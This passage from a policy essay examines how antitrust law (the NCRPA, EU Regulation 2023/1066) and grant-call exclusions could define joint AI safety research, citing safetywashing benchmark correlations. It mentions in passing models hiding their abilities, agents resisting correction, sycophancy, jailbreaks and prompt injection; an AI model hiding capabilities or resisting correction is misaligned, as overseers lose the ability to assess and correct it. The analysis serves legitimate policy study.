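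If a statute had protected joint research "within the scope of the NIST consortium," its meaning would have changed when these texts changed, without a vote in Congress. A joint study of fairness that two companies started in 2024 might no longer have been clearly protected, while a project to speed up adoption of their products might have had a stronger claim to protection than before. Existing consortium members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes, but companies relying on an exemption would not have had even that warning.

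### Two expert lists

Researchers have also tried to decide which safety topics rivals can work on together, though mostly with governments in mind. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) argue that the danger to national security from cooperating on AI with a country such as China depends on the area of research. They judge areas by three kinds of risk.

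Joint research with a rival can be judged by three risks. The work may advance dangerous capabilities, either for everyone or for the rival in particular. It may expose sensitive information, such as how a country builds its best models. Cooperation may also give the rival an opening to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. These criteria concern what the research produces and reveals, so a safety motive doesn't help a project that does badly on them.

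On this basis they consider verification mechanisms and shared protocols suitable areas for joint research. Verification mechanisms are ways to check a claim about an AI system without seeing everything inside it, such as a claim that a data center is not training a model above an agreed size. These tools are meant for parties who distrust each other, so both sides can inspect them, and improving them does little to make a model more capable. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as those for reporting an incident. They are useful only if others know them, so they contain little that a rival could steal.

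The instruction-following project would do poorly by these standards. The training method could make both sides' models more capable and would reveal how each side trains them. Two countries would take much less risk by exchanging a short description of the attacks that defeat their models, though each would want to be sure that the other had fixed its models before passing the attacks around.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) has a wider aim. It came out of a conference in Singapore in April 2025 that included researchers from American and Chinese institutions and from competing developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It sorts technical safety research into three groups:

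- risk assessment, which covers measuring how likely and how severe a harm is;
- development, which covers building systems that are trustworthy and secure from the start;
- control, which covers monitoring systems after release and stepping in when something goes wrong.

The three groups follow the stages of an AI system's life, and each is meant to catch what the others miss. The list describes the field well but is too broad to define what rivals may do together. Development includes specifying what a system should do and training it to do that reliably, which also describes ordinary product work. An exemption for all three groups would cover the instruction-following project and much of what frontier developers compete on.

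The document is more useful on the narrower subject of what it calls areas of mutual interest. It suggests that competitors have reason to share some safety advances that give nobody much of a competitive edge, and compares this to how aircraft makers such as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on safety information and standards. An antitrust rule could use the same idea, since companies give up little competition when they cooperate on something that doesn't help them win customers. But safety can itself win customers, as it would in the instruction-following project.

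### From rival states to rival companies

The effect on dangerous capabilities is the criterion that carries over best from countries to companies. If joint research brings everyone closer to a model that can run a cyberattack by itself, it matters little whether the partners are countries or companies. An ordinary antitrust case has no obvious place for this concern, so a special rule for safety research would have to add it.

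The fear of strengthening a rival mostly does not carry over from governments to companies. The US government may have good reasons not to help the Chinese military catch up, but when one American company helps another catch up, customers often benefit. Antitrust problems arise when the two companies stop competing, not when one becomes stronger. Sabotage is also a smaller worry between companies in the same country, because they can sign contracts and sue each other.

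Rival governments and rival companies have different secrets to protect. A government would worry most about model weights and weapons knowledge. For companies, a release date or planned price can be just as sensitive, but a list written for diplomats has no reason to include either. Rival states would be wary of sharing a detailed test of bioweapons knowledge, because the questions alone could convey some of that knowledge. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, have already tested each other's models, and they could do such work with a government laboratory observing.

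The two areas that Bucknall and colleagues favor, protocols and verification, need the most care. Between companies, a protocol for reporting incidents is harmless, but a protocol for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release carries the same risk as the Forum's work on common thresholds. Verification raises the same problem because two governments will not promise to hold back unless each can check that the other has done so, and two companies in a cartel need the same kind of check. Congress could still permit joint work on both if it limited the permission to developing the tools and kept agreements about releases under a separate provision, as the Schiff–Banks bill does.

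## Research joint venture law and the written scope of a venture

A U.S. law has covered joint research by competitors since 1984, and it doesn't rely on a definition of safety. It originally covered only research. The U.S. Congress' *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (NCRPA, 1993) extended it to joint production, and a 2004 amendment added organizations that write technical standards. The NCRPA, now at 15 U.S.C. 4301 to 4306, lists the activities that make up a joint venture and excludes certain commercial conduct. Companies that want its full protection also write their own description of the venture, called the notified scope, and file it with the government.

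### Which activities qualify

Section 4301 defines a joint venture as "any group of activities" that two or more persons undertake for one or more of these purposes:

- theoretical analysis, experimentation or systematic study;
- developing or testing basic engineering techniques;
- applying scientific or technical findings for experiments and demonstrations, which includes making and testing models and prototypes;
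- producing a product, process or service, and testing connected with that production;
- collecting, exchanging and analyzing research or production information.

The parties do not have to set up a new company. They may run shared facilities, keep their work secret, apply for patents and license the results. Felstead thinks that jointly designing red-teaming protocols or exchanging benchmarks of model robustness would probably qualify.

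The "purposes" on the list are activities such as experimentation, and the companies' reasons for experimenting don't matter. The instruction-following project would qualify without anyone having to decide whether it was mainly about safety. A project to make models write better software would also qualify, as would training a new frontier model together, since the list includes producing a product.

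The NCRPA treats product research the same as safety research, so companies have no reason under the act to disguise one as the other. This breadth may alarm people who fear that rivals will merge their core research under a safety label, but Congress can allow it because the act gives companies much less protection than an antitrust exemption would.

### Conduct that the act excludes

Section 4301 then excludes eight kinds of conduct from the definition. The parties cannot rely on the act if they divide a market among themselves, restrict production outside the venture, or agree on how any of them will market or provide its products. Narrow exceptions to the last exclusion allow the parties to distribute the venture's own product among themselves and license inventions that came out of the venture. Two developers could train a model together and each take a copy, but the act would not cover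 an agreement on when and to whom each would sell it.

Other exclusions depend on what the venture needs. Competitors may exchange information about costs, prices, sales or marketing only if it is "reasonably required" to carry out the venture's purpose. The same test applies to information about production outside the venture. If training a commercial model counts as production, which seems likely, the two companies in the instruction-following project could share details of their own training runs only as far as the experiments required. Each might have to show the other how it trained its model to rank instructions, but probably not how it chose the data for the rest of the training. The Schiff–Banks bill has no such test.

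The act's protections don't cover excluded conduct, so a court judges it under ordinary antitrust law. Exclusion doesn't itself make the conduct illegal, though some of it would be illegal per se.

### The protection a venture gets

Section 4302 requires courts to judge a qualifying venture by the rule of reason, rather than treat it as illegal per se, under both federal antitrust law and similar state laws. Companies get this protection without filing anything. The rule probably changes little for most joint research, which courts would judge by the rule of reason anyway.

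The court must consider effects on competition in research and development as well as in products. A plaintiff could therefore object to two leading developers pooling their main research even before they had anything to sell. The companies could point to developers in China, because the court may consider worldwide capacity where appropriate.

Section 4303 limits damages only for ventures that file a notice. A customer who proves a loss of $10 million can normally collect $30 million. If the loss came from conduct within the scope described in the venture's notice, the customer gets $10 million plus interest and legal costs. The limit also applies when a state sues for damages and when anyone sues under a state antitrust law. It does not apply to conduct that violates an earlier court order against the venture. The government can still sue to stop an entire venture.

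Section 4304 lets a company recover its legal fees if it defeats a frivolous or bad-faith claim. Winning plaintiffs still recover theirs, as they normally do in antitrust cases.

Companies that write standards together have less protection than those that do research together. The act covers the standards organization, which must be open, balance the interests involved, decide by consensus, and offer due process and appeals. It expressly does not change the liability of a company that takes part in an unlawful standards activity and stands to benefit directly from it. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic go ahead with their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, they could still owe triple damages for what they agreed there, even if that body qualified and filed, unless they could also present the work as a research venture.

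### How companies file

Filing is voluntary and has four steps:

1. Within 90 days of signing a written agreement to form the venture, any party may notify the attorney general and the FTC on the venture's behalf.
2. The notification names the parties and discloses the venture's "nature and objectives". If the venture will produce something, it also gives the nationality of each party and of whoever controls that party.
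3. Within 30 days, one of the agencies publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice names the parties and describes the planned activity "in general terms".
4. The limit on damages takes effect when the notice appears, or at the end of the 30 days if the notice is late.

Neither agency approves the venture. The rest of the filing stays confidential, so an excluded competitor usually sees only a short summary of its rivals' joint work. The venture must report any membership change within 90 days and can file again to cover new activities.

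The act ties its limit on damages to the date of the lawsuit. Read literally, the limit therefore covers conduct from before a venture filed its notice, as long as the plaintiff sues after that filing and the conduct fits the description in the notice. By contrast, the U.S. Senate text of the Schiff–Banks bill requires companies that agree on a delay to notify the government before they start.

The scope stated in a venture's filing affects only damages. If two companies file a description of joint research on jailbreaks and then start working on deception, courts still apply the rule of reason to the new work if the companies' contract covers it. But a plaintiff who proves harm from that work can collect triple damages. Companies therefore have good reason to describe their ventures broadly, and the act does not require a particular level of detail. Courts may have to decide whether a vague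 description covers a particular project.

### How broadly AI consortia describe their work

A filing can describe a venture in broad terms. MLCommons, an industry group best known for its speed tests of AI hardware, filed in September 2020 with more than 40 members, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Nvidia, Alibaba and Baidu. According to the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2020), the group planned "to advance the scientific field of machine learning" and to increase the technology's positive impact on society. It also planned to carry out or sponsor joint research on measuring and validating machine learning, and to publish the results.

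Almost any AI research advances the field of machine learning. MLCommons has since published a safety benchmark, which fits this description as well as its speed tests do. A joint project to train more capable models would arguably fit too, although the emphasis on measurement suggests that the founders intended something more modest.

The description ends with any other activities that the board "may from time to time approve". Read literally, this would let the members widen their own protection without telling anyone. A court might well reject that reading. The act requires ventures to disclose their objectives and provides for further filings to extend the protection, and neither rule would make much sense if a board vote could extend it.

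MLCommons has kept its filing up to date. It reported changes in its membership in December 2024, according to the Department of Justice, and filed again on January 29, 2026. The department's notice of the second filing appeared on March 26, well after the 30-day period, but under the act a venture does not lose its protection because of such a delay.

The Coalition for Secure AI describes its scope much more precisely. It started in July 2024 under OASIS Open, a nonprofit that develops open standards, and its founding sponsors included Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Biggies Launch Secure by Design AI Coalition*. The coalition's *CoSAI Charter* (2024) calls its scope "broad by design", but limits it to security risks specific to AI systems, such as model theft, poisoned training data, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions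 in material that a model reads.

The charter also does not envision the project covering misinformation, hallucinations, hateful or abusive content, bias, or the generation of malware or phishing messages. The members therefore work together on attacks against AI systems and leave out most of the harmful text a model might write. By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum, which has several of the same members, counts help from AI models with offensive hacking among its main concerns.

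The instruction-following project would be only partly within the coalition's scope. Training a model to rank its instructions properly makes it harder to hijack with prompt injection, which the scope covers, and harder to talk into writing malware, which it does not. The charter has no rule for work that does both. It also doesn't exclude work for enhancing capabilities, though it does leave out hallucinations, a topic close to ordinary product research.

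The coalition releases its documents and code under open licenses, so competitors outside it can use the results. It does not appear to have filed an NCRPA notification of its own.

The Frontier Model Forum does not appear to have filed one either. A filing normally leads to a public notice, but companies can withdraw the filing before the notice is published, and they then lose the limit on damages. The Forum's members would probably find it hard to file now for their existing information-sharing agreement, because they signed it in March 2025 and the 90 days for filing ended that summer. A new written agreement to form a venture would presumably start a new 90-day period.

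If the Forum did file, it could adapt the description in its March 2025 response to a White House request for comments, which said that the Forum develops best practices for managing "the most significant national security and public safety risks" of frontier AI (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). That scope would be far narrower than the MLCommons text. It would cover an exchange of tests for biological weapons skills, but an early study of whether models hide their abilities might not count as "managing" a risk. Broader wording would protect such a study from triple damages, but it would give outsiders less assurance that the members were working only on safety.

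| Body | What it says it does | Limits in the text | NCRPA notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons, 2020 filing | Advance machine learning; joint research on measurement and validation | None; the board can approve other activities | Yes, with updates since |
| Coalition for Secure AI, 2024 charter | Reduce security risks specific to AI systems | No content safety, including hallucinations, bias and malware generation | None apparent |
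| Frontier Model Forum, 2025 response | Develop best practices for managing the most significant security and public safety risks | Only the most significant risks of frontier AI | None apparent |

### The EU's research exemption

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Article 101(3) exempts those that bring enough benefit to make up for the harm. A block exemption applies this exemption to a whole category of agreements. The European Commission's web page *Horizontal Block Exemptions* describes qualifying agreements as "more beneficial than harmful". Companies check for themselves whether they meet the conditions and don't have to file anything.

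The European Commission's current exemption for research, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066*, took effect in July 2023 and lasts 12 years. It defines research and development as activities aimed at acquiring know-how about products, technologies or processes, along with theoretical analysis, experiments and technical testing. As in the NCRPA, the definition does not depend on safety. The regulation lists better products, faster launches and lower prices among the expected benefits of joint research, so the commercial side of the instruction-following project would count in its favor.

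The regulation is stricter about who can use it. Competitors must together hold no more than 25% of the market when they sign. If they sell the results jointly, their protection continues for seven years regardless of their market shares. After that, it lasts only while their combined share stays within 25%, according to Taylor Wessing's *New block exemption regulation for research and development agreements* (2023). Any two of the leading frontier developers could easily exceed this limit, depending on how the authorities defined the market. They would then have to show that their agreement was lawful, though under the regulation there is no presumption that it is unlawful.

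The market-share limit applies only to companies that compete in products or technologies that the research could improve or replace. According to the regulation's introduction, companies may not be competing in this sense when the research "is not yet targeted at a specific objective" or is not closely related to a particular product. Two large developers might therefore be able to study how deception arises in neural networks without worrying about their market share. If they went on to build a deception monitor for their commercial models, the limit would probably apply, because making a product safer also improves it. The limit would apply to the instruction-following project from the start.

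This exception comes closer than anything else in the NCRPA to separating safety research from work that makes models more capable, though it was not written for that purpose. It favors research that is far from any product, so it leaves out some of the most useful safety work and would include basic research on capabilities.

The rules on sharing results could be a bigger surprise for companies that want to limit a project to safety. All parties must have full access to the final results, for both further research and commercial use, as soon as the results are available. They may charge each other for access, but not so much that the price blocks it in practice. If they do not plan to sell the results jointly, each must also give the others any existing know-how that is indispensable for using the results. A developer could therefore have to explain part of its training process to a rival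 because the joint method was useless without that knowledge.

Under the Schiff–Banks bill, by contrast, a company that receives information must have controls that limit its use for purposes other than security. Two developers who wrote such limits into a European contract would risk losing the block exemption, at least if the limits covered further research. The regulation allows some restrictions on commercial use, such as limiting it to particular fields, so the developers might be able to confine sales or deployment to safety products. Universities and research institutes are allowed to agree to use the results only for further research.

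Some restrictions rule out the exemption whatever the companies' market share. The regulation's introduction lists fixing the prices charged to outsiders, limiting output or sales, limiting a party's freedom to sell to customers who approach it unprompted, and stopping a party from doing unrelated research. Authorities can withdraw the exemption from a particular agreement, including one that would substantially restrict competition in innovation, according to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on adoption of the new Horizontal Block Exemption Regulations*.

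| | NCRPA | EU Regulation 2023/1066 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Rule of reason; actual instead of triple damages after filing | The ban on restrictive agreements does not apply |
| Research covered | Study, experiments, engineering techniques, testing, exchange of research information | Acquiring know-how, analysis, experiments, technical testing |
| Safety purpose required | No | No |
| Market-share limit | None | 25% for competitors |
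| Access to results | Up to the parties | Full access for all parties, with some exceptions |
| Filing | Needed only for the limit on damages | None |
| Agreements to limit output | Outside the definition, except for the venture's own production | Normally rule out the exemption |

### Adapting the act to AI safety

Since the NCRPA already covers most joint safety research, proposals to change it are mainly about pauses. In his November 2025 paper, Felstead proposes letting companies restrict output if they can show that the restriction is linked to reducing a risk. They would have to agree on the restriction through a transparent and reviewable process, limit how long it lasts, and use it only in response to specific triggers, such as a newly discovered vulnerability. He repeated the proposal in a shorter article in March 2026, comparing it to the act's original aim. The act's supporters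 argued in the 1980s that fear of lawsuits was holding back American technology, and Felstead thinks the same fear now holds back safety work.

The amendment would also need to change the act's separate exclusion for agreements that restrict a party's other research, because Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme would stop research as well as sales. The only exception to that exclusion is for restrictions needed to keep someone from misusing the venture's confidential information. If Congress changed only the exclusions on output, the act would protect agreements to delay a release but not agreements to stop training.

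Even a complete amendment would only move pauses from per se illegality to the rule of reason, and after the engineers' case, companies could not count on a safety argument there. To protect a pause reasonably well from lawsuits, Congress would have to tell courts to weigh safety in its own right or exempt pauses from antitrust law.

Felstead also raises the possibility that a shared auditor could count as a standards organization under the act. This looks less promising. The auditor would have to use open, consensus-based procedures, which suit writing a standard better than making a decision about one company's model. And the act would protect the auditor, while the companies that paused would be the most likely to be sued.

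Schnabel and Crane raise a more basic objection in Just Security. They write that NCRPA notification "will generally not be available" for AI security work, because the research moves fast and formal contracts often don't suit it. The act's wording partly supports them. Its definition of a joint venture seems broad enough to include informal cooperation, as Felstead notes, but it guarantees the rule of reason only to people who are making or performing a contract. Two researchers who compare notes over lunch have no contract, so they probably can't rely on that guarantee.

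But companies could sign the contract first. A group of developers could make one general agreement to exchange research information about jailbreaks, deception and similar problems, and file it once. Their researchers could then call each other whenever they found something, and would need a lawyer only if the conversation strayed from the agreed subjects. Six large rivals in the Forum agreed on such a contract in 2025, though it took them a year. Filing would not delay the exchange, since the companies could file up to 90 days after signing.

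A general agreement could not cover joint limits on releasing new models, because the NCRPA excludes them. It would also not protect a company that had not signed it. For example, a startup that discovered a dangerous flaw in several companies' models would have to join the venture before it could count on the act's protection, and the venture would then have 90 days to report its new member.

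## Excluding research that improves general capabilities

The NCRPA excludes certain commercial conduct, but it protects research that makes models more capable as it does any other research. The other laws, bills and charters described so far don't expressly exclude such research either. Some researchers and funders think a definition of safety research has to exclude it. A more capable model usually makes fewer mistakes, so without an exclusion companies could present almost any improvement as a safety gain.

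### Exclusions in grant calls

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and two philanthropies, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, offered $20 million for research on safe AI. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) rules out projects whose safety benefit would come "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics unrelated to safety". It gives accuracy on standard tasks as an example of such a metric. A team could not, for example, get a grant to make a medical system more accurate on the grounds that accurate systems harm fewer patients.

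This wording concerns how a project improves safety and sets no limit on side effects, so a project that works directly on a safety problem stays eligible even if it also produces a much more capable model. A forum post about the call, *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, overstates the clause when it describes it as excluding research with "high capabilities externalities", meaning large capability gains as a side effect. The instruction-following project would train models directly to follow their developers' rules, so its safety benefit would not be a by-product of better accuracy. Instruction following is hardly "unrelated to safety", even if a reviewer considers it a standard performance metric.

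NSF also required applicants to define the safety property they wanted, list their assumptions about the system's surroundings and explain how they would test for the property. This requirement may have kept out more capability-enhancing work than the exclusion did, because such a plan is hard to write for a project that only makes a model more capable. An antitrust rule could require companies to write a similar plan before starting a joint project.

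NSF also excluded research on securing AI systems against adversaries, which probably ruled out work on jailbreaks. An antitrust rule with the same exclusion would leave out one of the main things that frontier developers already share. NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards under the program.

A more recent exclusion comes from a funding call backed in part by Google DeepMind, a frontier developer. On June 11, 2026, the company and its partners offered up to $10 million for research on the risks of many AI agents interacting, according to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026). Individual grants run up to $1 million, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*.

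The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics*, the call's list of exclusions, includes "capability advancement". It excludes work aimed mainly at making agents more capable "in the absence of a clear safety motivation". This test depends on the project's purpose, so applicants could pass it by describing a safety motivation. But the list also excludes, "regardless of framing", any project whose main contribution is a system that performs better at a task, if the safety analysis is "secondary or post hoc". Reviewers can therefore judge a project by what it would produce, not only by its stated aim.

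This wording would suit an antitrust rule better than NSF's, because a court could compare the planned experiments with the planned safety analysis. It would exclude a product project with a safety chapter added at the end, but probably not the instruction-following project if the two companies had planned serious safety tests from the start. Google DeepMind's support doesn't mean that it would accept such a limit on its own research, since the rule binds only the applicants.

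Other current funders have no general exclusion for research that improves capabilities. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic partner in the same call, runs its own program with grants of up to $5 million. The program's agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, excludes product engineering and capability tests with no clear link to safety, but not research that might make models more capable. Schmidt Sciences instead asks applicants to study when oversight methods change what a model aims for "rather than merely improving supervised-task performance". Thinking Machines, an AI developer, also offers safety grants. Its criteria, listed in *Safety Research Grants*, cover relevance, feasibility, sound measurement and simplicity, but not capability gains.

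### The argument for avoiding capability gains

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) make the fullest argument for an exclusion in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide for researchers who want to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. They point out that a more capable model avoids some accidents but is more dangerous if someone misuses it or if people lose control of it.

A method that raises a model's score on a safety test clearly makes the model safer if its general capabilities stay the same. If the method also raises those capabilities, it is hard to tell whether the model is safer, because the added capability may create more risk than the method removes. Hendrycks and Mazeika call that added capability a "capabilities externality".

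One recommendation is that safety researchers at least improve the balance between safety and capabilities, and that more cautious researchers avoid general capability gains altogether. A method that made a model much more honest and slightly better at mathematics would meet the weaker standard but not the stricter one.

The advice would narrow several popular research topics. Making a model more truthful, for example, can mean making it more accurate, more honest or better calibrated, meaning that its confidence better matches how often it is right. Accuracy is a general capability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest working on honesty and calibration instead. They are also wary of training models on users' preferences across ordinary tasks, because users prefer smarter models. The instruction-following project would raise a similar concern.

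Hendrycks and Mazeika propose checking a method by measuring its effect first on a safety goal and then on standard tests of general capability. They apply this to anomaly detection, which means recognizing inputs unlike those a model was trained on. More accurate image models tend to be better at detecting anomalies, but some methods improve detection with little change in accuracy.

One objection to this exclusion is that some dangers appear only in more capable models, so safety researchers need to build those models. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that safety researchers can study many useful problems now and leave capability advances to others. That answer works for a university laboratory but not for frontier developers, who are the ones making those advances. If two of them kept capability-enhancing work out of a joint project, each would continue it alone.

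Excluding research that improves general capabilities would also suit an antitrust enforcer, though for almost the opposite reason. Hendrycks and Mazeika worry that safety research will speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. An enforcer would worry that rivals who pooled their main research would stop competing, which could slow progress. Joint work that made models slightly more capable but left competition intact would therefore trouble the safety researchers but not the enforcer.

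| Text | What it excludes or advises against | What someone has to judge | Instruction-following project |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF call, 2023 | Safety gains that are mainly a by-product of better standard performance | How the project improves safety | Probably eligible on this point |
| Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022 | General capability gains, under their more cautious advice | The size of the side effects | Advised against if it raises general capabilities |
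| Multi-agent call, 2026 | Work whose main contribution is better performance at a task | What the project mainly produces | Passes this test if safety analysis is central, but the call excludes single-agent work |

### Measuring the overlap

Hendrycks and Mazeika both later worked on a study that tried to measure how far safety tests overlap with general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use the title word for presenting capability gains as safety progress. Their method has three steps:

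1. They collected the scores of a group of language models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense, and put all the scores on the same scale.
2. They combined each model's 12 scores into one capabilities score.
3. They ranked the models by that score and by their results on a safety benchmark, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

In the second step, a model's capabilities score is a weighted sum of its rescaled results on 12 tests. Principal component analysis picks the weights that spread the models' scores out as much as possible while keeping the overall size of the weights fixed. This single score captured about 71% of the variation in the 26 chat models' test results.

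The third step gives a rank correlation, which is 100% when the two rankings are identical and −100% when one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between the math sections of two American college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT. They treat correlations below 40% as low. The table gives some of their results for chat models, where a higher score always means a safer model.

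| Subject | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −28.4% to −42.8% |
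| Not just repeating the user's opinion | A sycophancy test | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP, biosecurity part | −87.5% |

Among models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability, so a company could have raised them just by training a larger model. More capable models did worse on some other benchmarks. Jailbreak resistance did not improve with general capability, which supports treating it as a separate safety problem.

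Whether a safety measure tracks general capabilities can depend more on how it is scored than on its subject. Ren and colleagues measured calibration in two common ways and compared each with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root mean square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score adds calibration error to a quantity that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so a model can improve its Brier score without getting better at estimating how likely it is to be right.

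Ren and colleagues conclude that verbal arguments are a poor guide to which safety benchmarks overlap with capability, and that the overlap is hard to predict. They want researchers to measure and report every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability. They also name grant applications as one cause of safetywashing, because researchers describe capability work as safety work to win funding. Protection from triple damages in antitrust suits would give companies a stronger reason to do the same.

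Ren and colleagues' conclusion about scalable oversight goes beyond what their data support. GPQA's creators meant its questions for experiments in which people supervise a model that knows more than they do. A more capable model answers more of the questions correctly, but that doesn't show whether a particular oversight method helps people catch its errors. Ren and colleagues' objection to researchers who report better answers as progress on oversight is better supported.

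The instruction-following example shows the same gap between a benchmark and a project. The two companies' training would look like capability research if they judged it by MT-Bench, which partly tests how well models follow instructions, but like safety research if they judged it by resistance to jailbreaks. They would presumably report the jailbreak results so that the work counted as safety research.

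### Later evidence

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. The results support the warning about overlap but raise doubts about how stable such correlations are.

One of the benchmarks, R-Judge, tests whether a model can identify unsafe behavior in records of what an agent did. Its usual score, F1, combines how many unsafe records the model catches with how often its warnings are correct. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, on a scale from −1 to 1, while the share of harmless records that the model correctly judged safe had a correlation of only 0.16. Both scores come from the same answers by the same models, so someone who wanted to show that R-Judge measured safety rather than capability could report the second score instead of F1.

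Another weakness of F1 is that a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge, p is 0.527, so this program would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results. A low correlation with capability would not have revealed this problem. Ren and colleagues also say that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

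The correlations changed a lot as Wang and colleagues added models. The correlation between recognizing harmless records and MMLU scores fell from 0.85 among the first nine models to 0.16 among 20. The correlation between recognizing harmless records and refusing harmful tasks was −0.64 among seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 among 18. When they drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

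This matters for any rule that relies on a cut-off such as 40%. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models for their main results, but two frontier developers would have only a handful of current models between them. The developers could get a high or low figure by chance, or by choosing which older models to include. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark and describe their analysis as exploratory, so their figures could also shift.

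### Safety as reducing harm by any route

Some scholars would define the field without reference to capability. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They reject definitions limited to future catastrophes, which push aside work on bias, privacy and misinformation, and definitions limited to engineering methods, which would leave out philosophy and much of policy.

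Their main practical argument is that the field will prevent the most harm if it ranks projects only by how much harm each is likely to prevent, because any other restriction risks excluding a useful project for a reason unrelated to its results. They do not discuss excluding research that improves general capabilities, but the argument extends easily to such exclusions, since a training method that prevents harm still does so if it also improves a product.

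Harding and Kirk-Giannini count scalable oversight and training on human feedback as safety research, though Ren and colleagues consider both closely tied to capability. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also allow one project to belong to several fields. On that view, the instruction-following project could be both safety research and product research, and nobody would have to choose between the two.

The disagreement matters less to a funder than to a court. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could accept that a capability gain counts against a project if it would cause harm elsewhere, because they want to rank projects by their effect on harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika could accept that such a project is safety research and still advise against it. A funder can weigh capability gains case by case, but a legal exemption either covers a project or doesn't, so whether the project counts as safety research matters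 much more in court.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini wrote about an academic field, where the definition affects who publishes together and whom governments consult, and one that is too broad does little harm. If an antitrust exemption used their definition, it would cover rivals who pooled most of their product research because they sincerely wanted their models to make fewer harmful errors. Customers would then lose much of the protection of antitrust law. The definition also depends on the researchers' aim, so it would bring back the problem of proving a motive, and it lacks the "exclusive purpose" condition in the Schiff–Banks bill.

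Ren and colleagues fear a form of safetywashing in which companies pass off better products as safer ones. A capability exclusion addresses that form, but not the one Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear, in which companies talk about distant catastrophes while resisting rules on present harms.

Published research gives some idea of how much a strict exclusion would remove. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed work and found 2,666 papers, then added 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. It kept the 383 that were mainly about AI, gave safety as a motivation and offered lessons beyond one narrow application.

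They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabeled training data or corrupted images. Other groups covered poor monitoring, badly specified systems, weak control, unsafe exploration by learning agents, deliberate attacks and changing conditions. The smallest group covered undesirable behavior, such as agents resisting correction, and included the few papers directly about existential risk.

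A strict capability exclusion would heavily affect the largest group, because making a classifier work on messy data is hard to distinguish from making it more accurate. In Ren and colleagues' results, scores on ImageNet-A, a benchmark of naturally difficult photographs, had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy. Yet a self-driving car that misreads a dirty road sign is an obvious safety problem, and many engineers would find it strange to exclude work on such errors.

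The review probably overstates how typical this work is of safety research at frontier developers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for words beginning with "robust", which bring in a lot of ordinary machine learning. Their search ended in November 2023, and they acknowledge that it missed much of the work companies and independent researchers publish outside journals. Their evidence shows that many researchers use "safety" broadly, but it doesn't settle whether competitors should be free to collaborate on everything the word covers.

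### What a measured test could do in a charter or statute

Measuring correlation with general capability would be most useful for joint benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum could require members to measure a benchmark's correlation across a large set of models from many companies, and publish the result, before they called it a safety benchmark. This would not require a change in the law, and a wrong result would do little damage because sharing a benchmark carries little antitrust risk anyway.

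A correlation cannot be used to decide which projects companies may start, because it describes how existing models performed on an existing benchmark, and a contract or an exemption has to cover research that has not yet produced results. A statute that listed particular tests would also go out of date. Once all the leading models score near the top of a test, small differences determine their ranking, and the correlation means little.

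Hendrycks and Mazeika's proposed check is closer to something companies could write into a contract, because it measures a particular method. The companies would train the same model with and without the method and compare the two versions on agreed tests of general capability. In the instruction-following project, each company could develop its own method, run this comparison and share the full training method only if general scores rose by less than an agreed margin. Otherwise, the companies would share attacks and safety results but not their methods.

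This would limit sharing rather than research, and companies could write it into a charter now. It would still leave room for argument, because a method that barely helps a small model might help a large one much more, and the companies would choose which size to test. The results would also be commercially sensitive, since a rival could learn from them how much a new technique was worth, so an independent tester might have to hold them.

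A statute could use the same checkpoint, but it would need another rule for the period before there were results, such as a list of permitted activities or a safety plan like the one NSF required. It would also have to protect work done in good faith up to the checkpoint. Otherwise companies could face triple damages because an experiment improved their models more than they expected.

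## The case against a special definition

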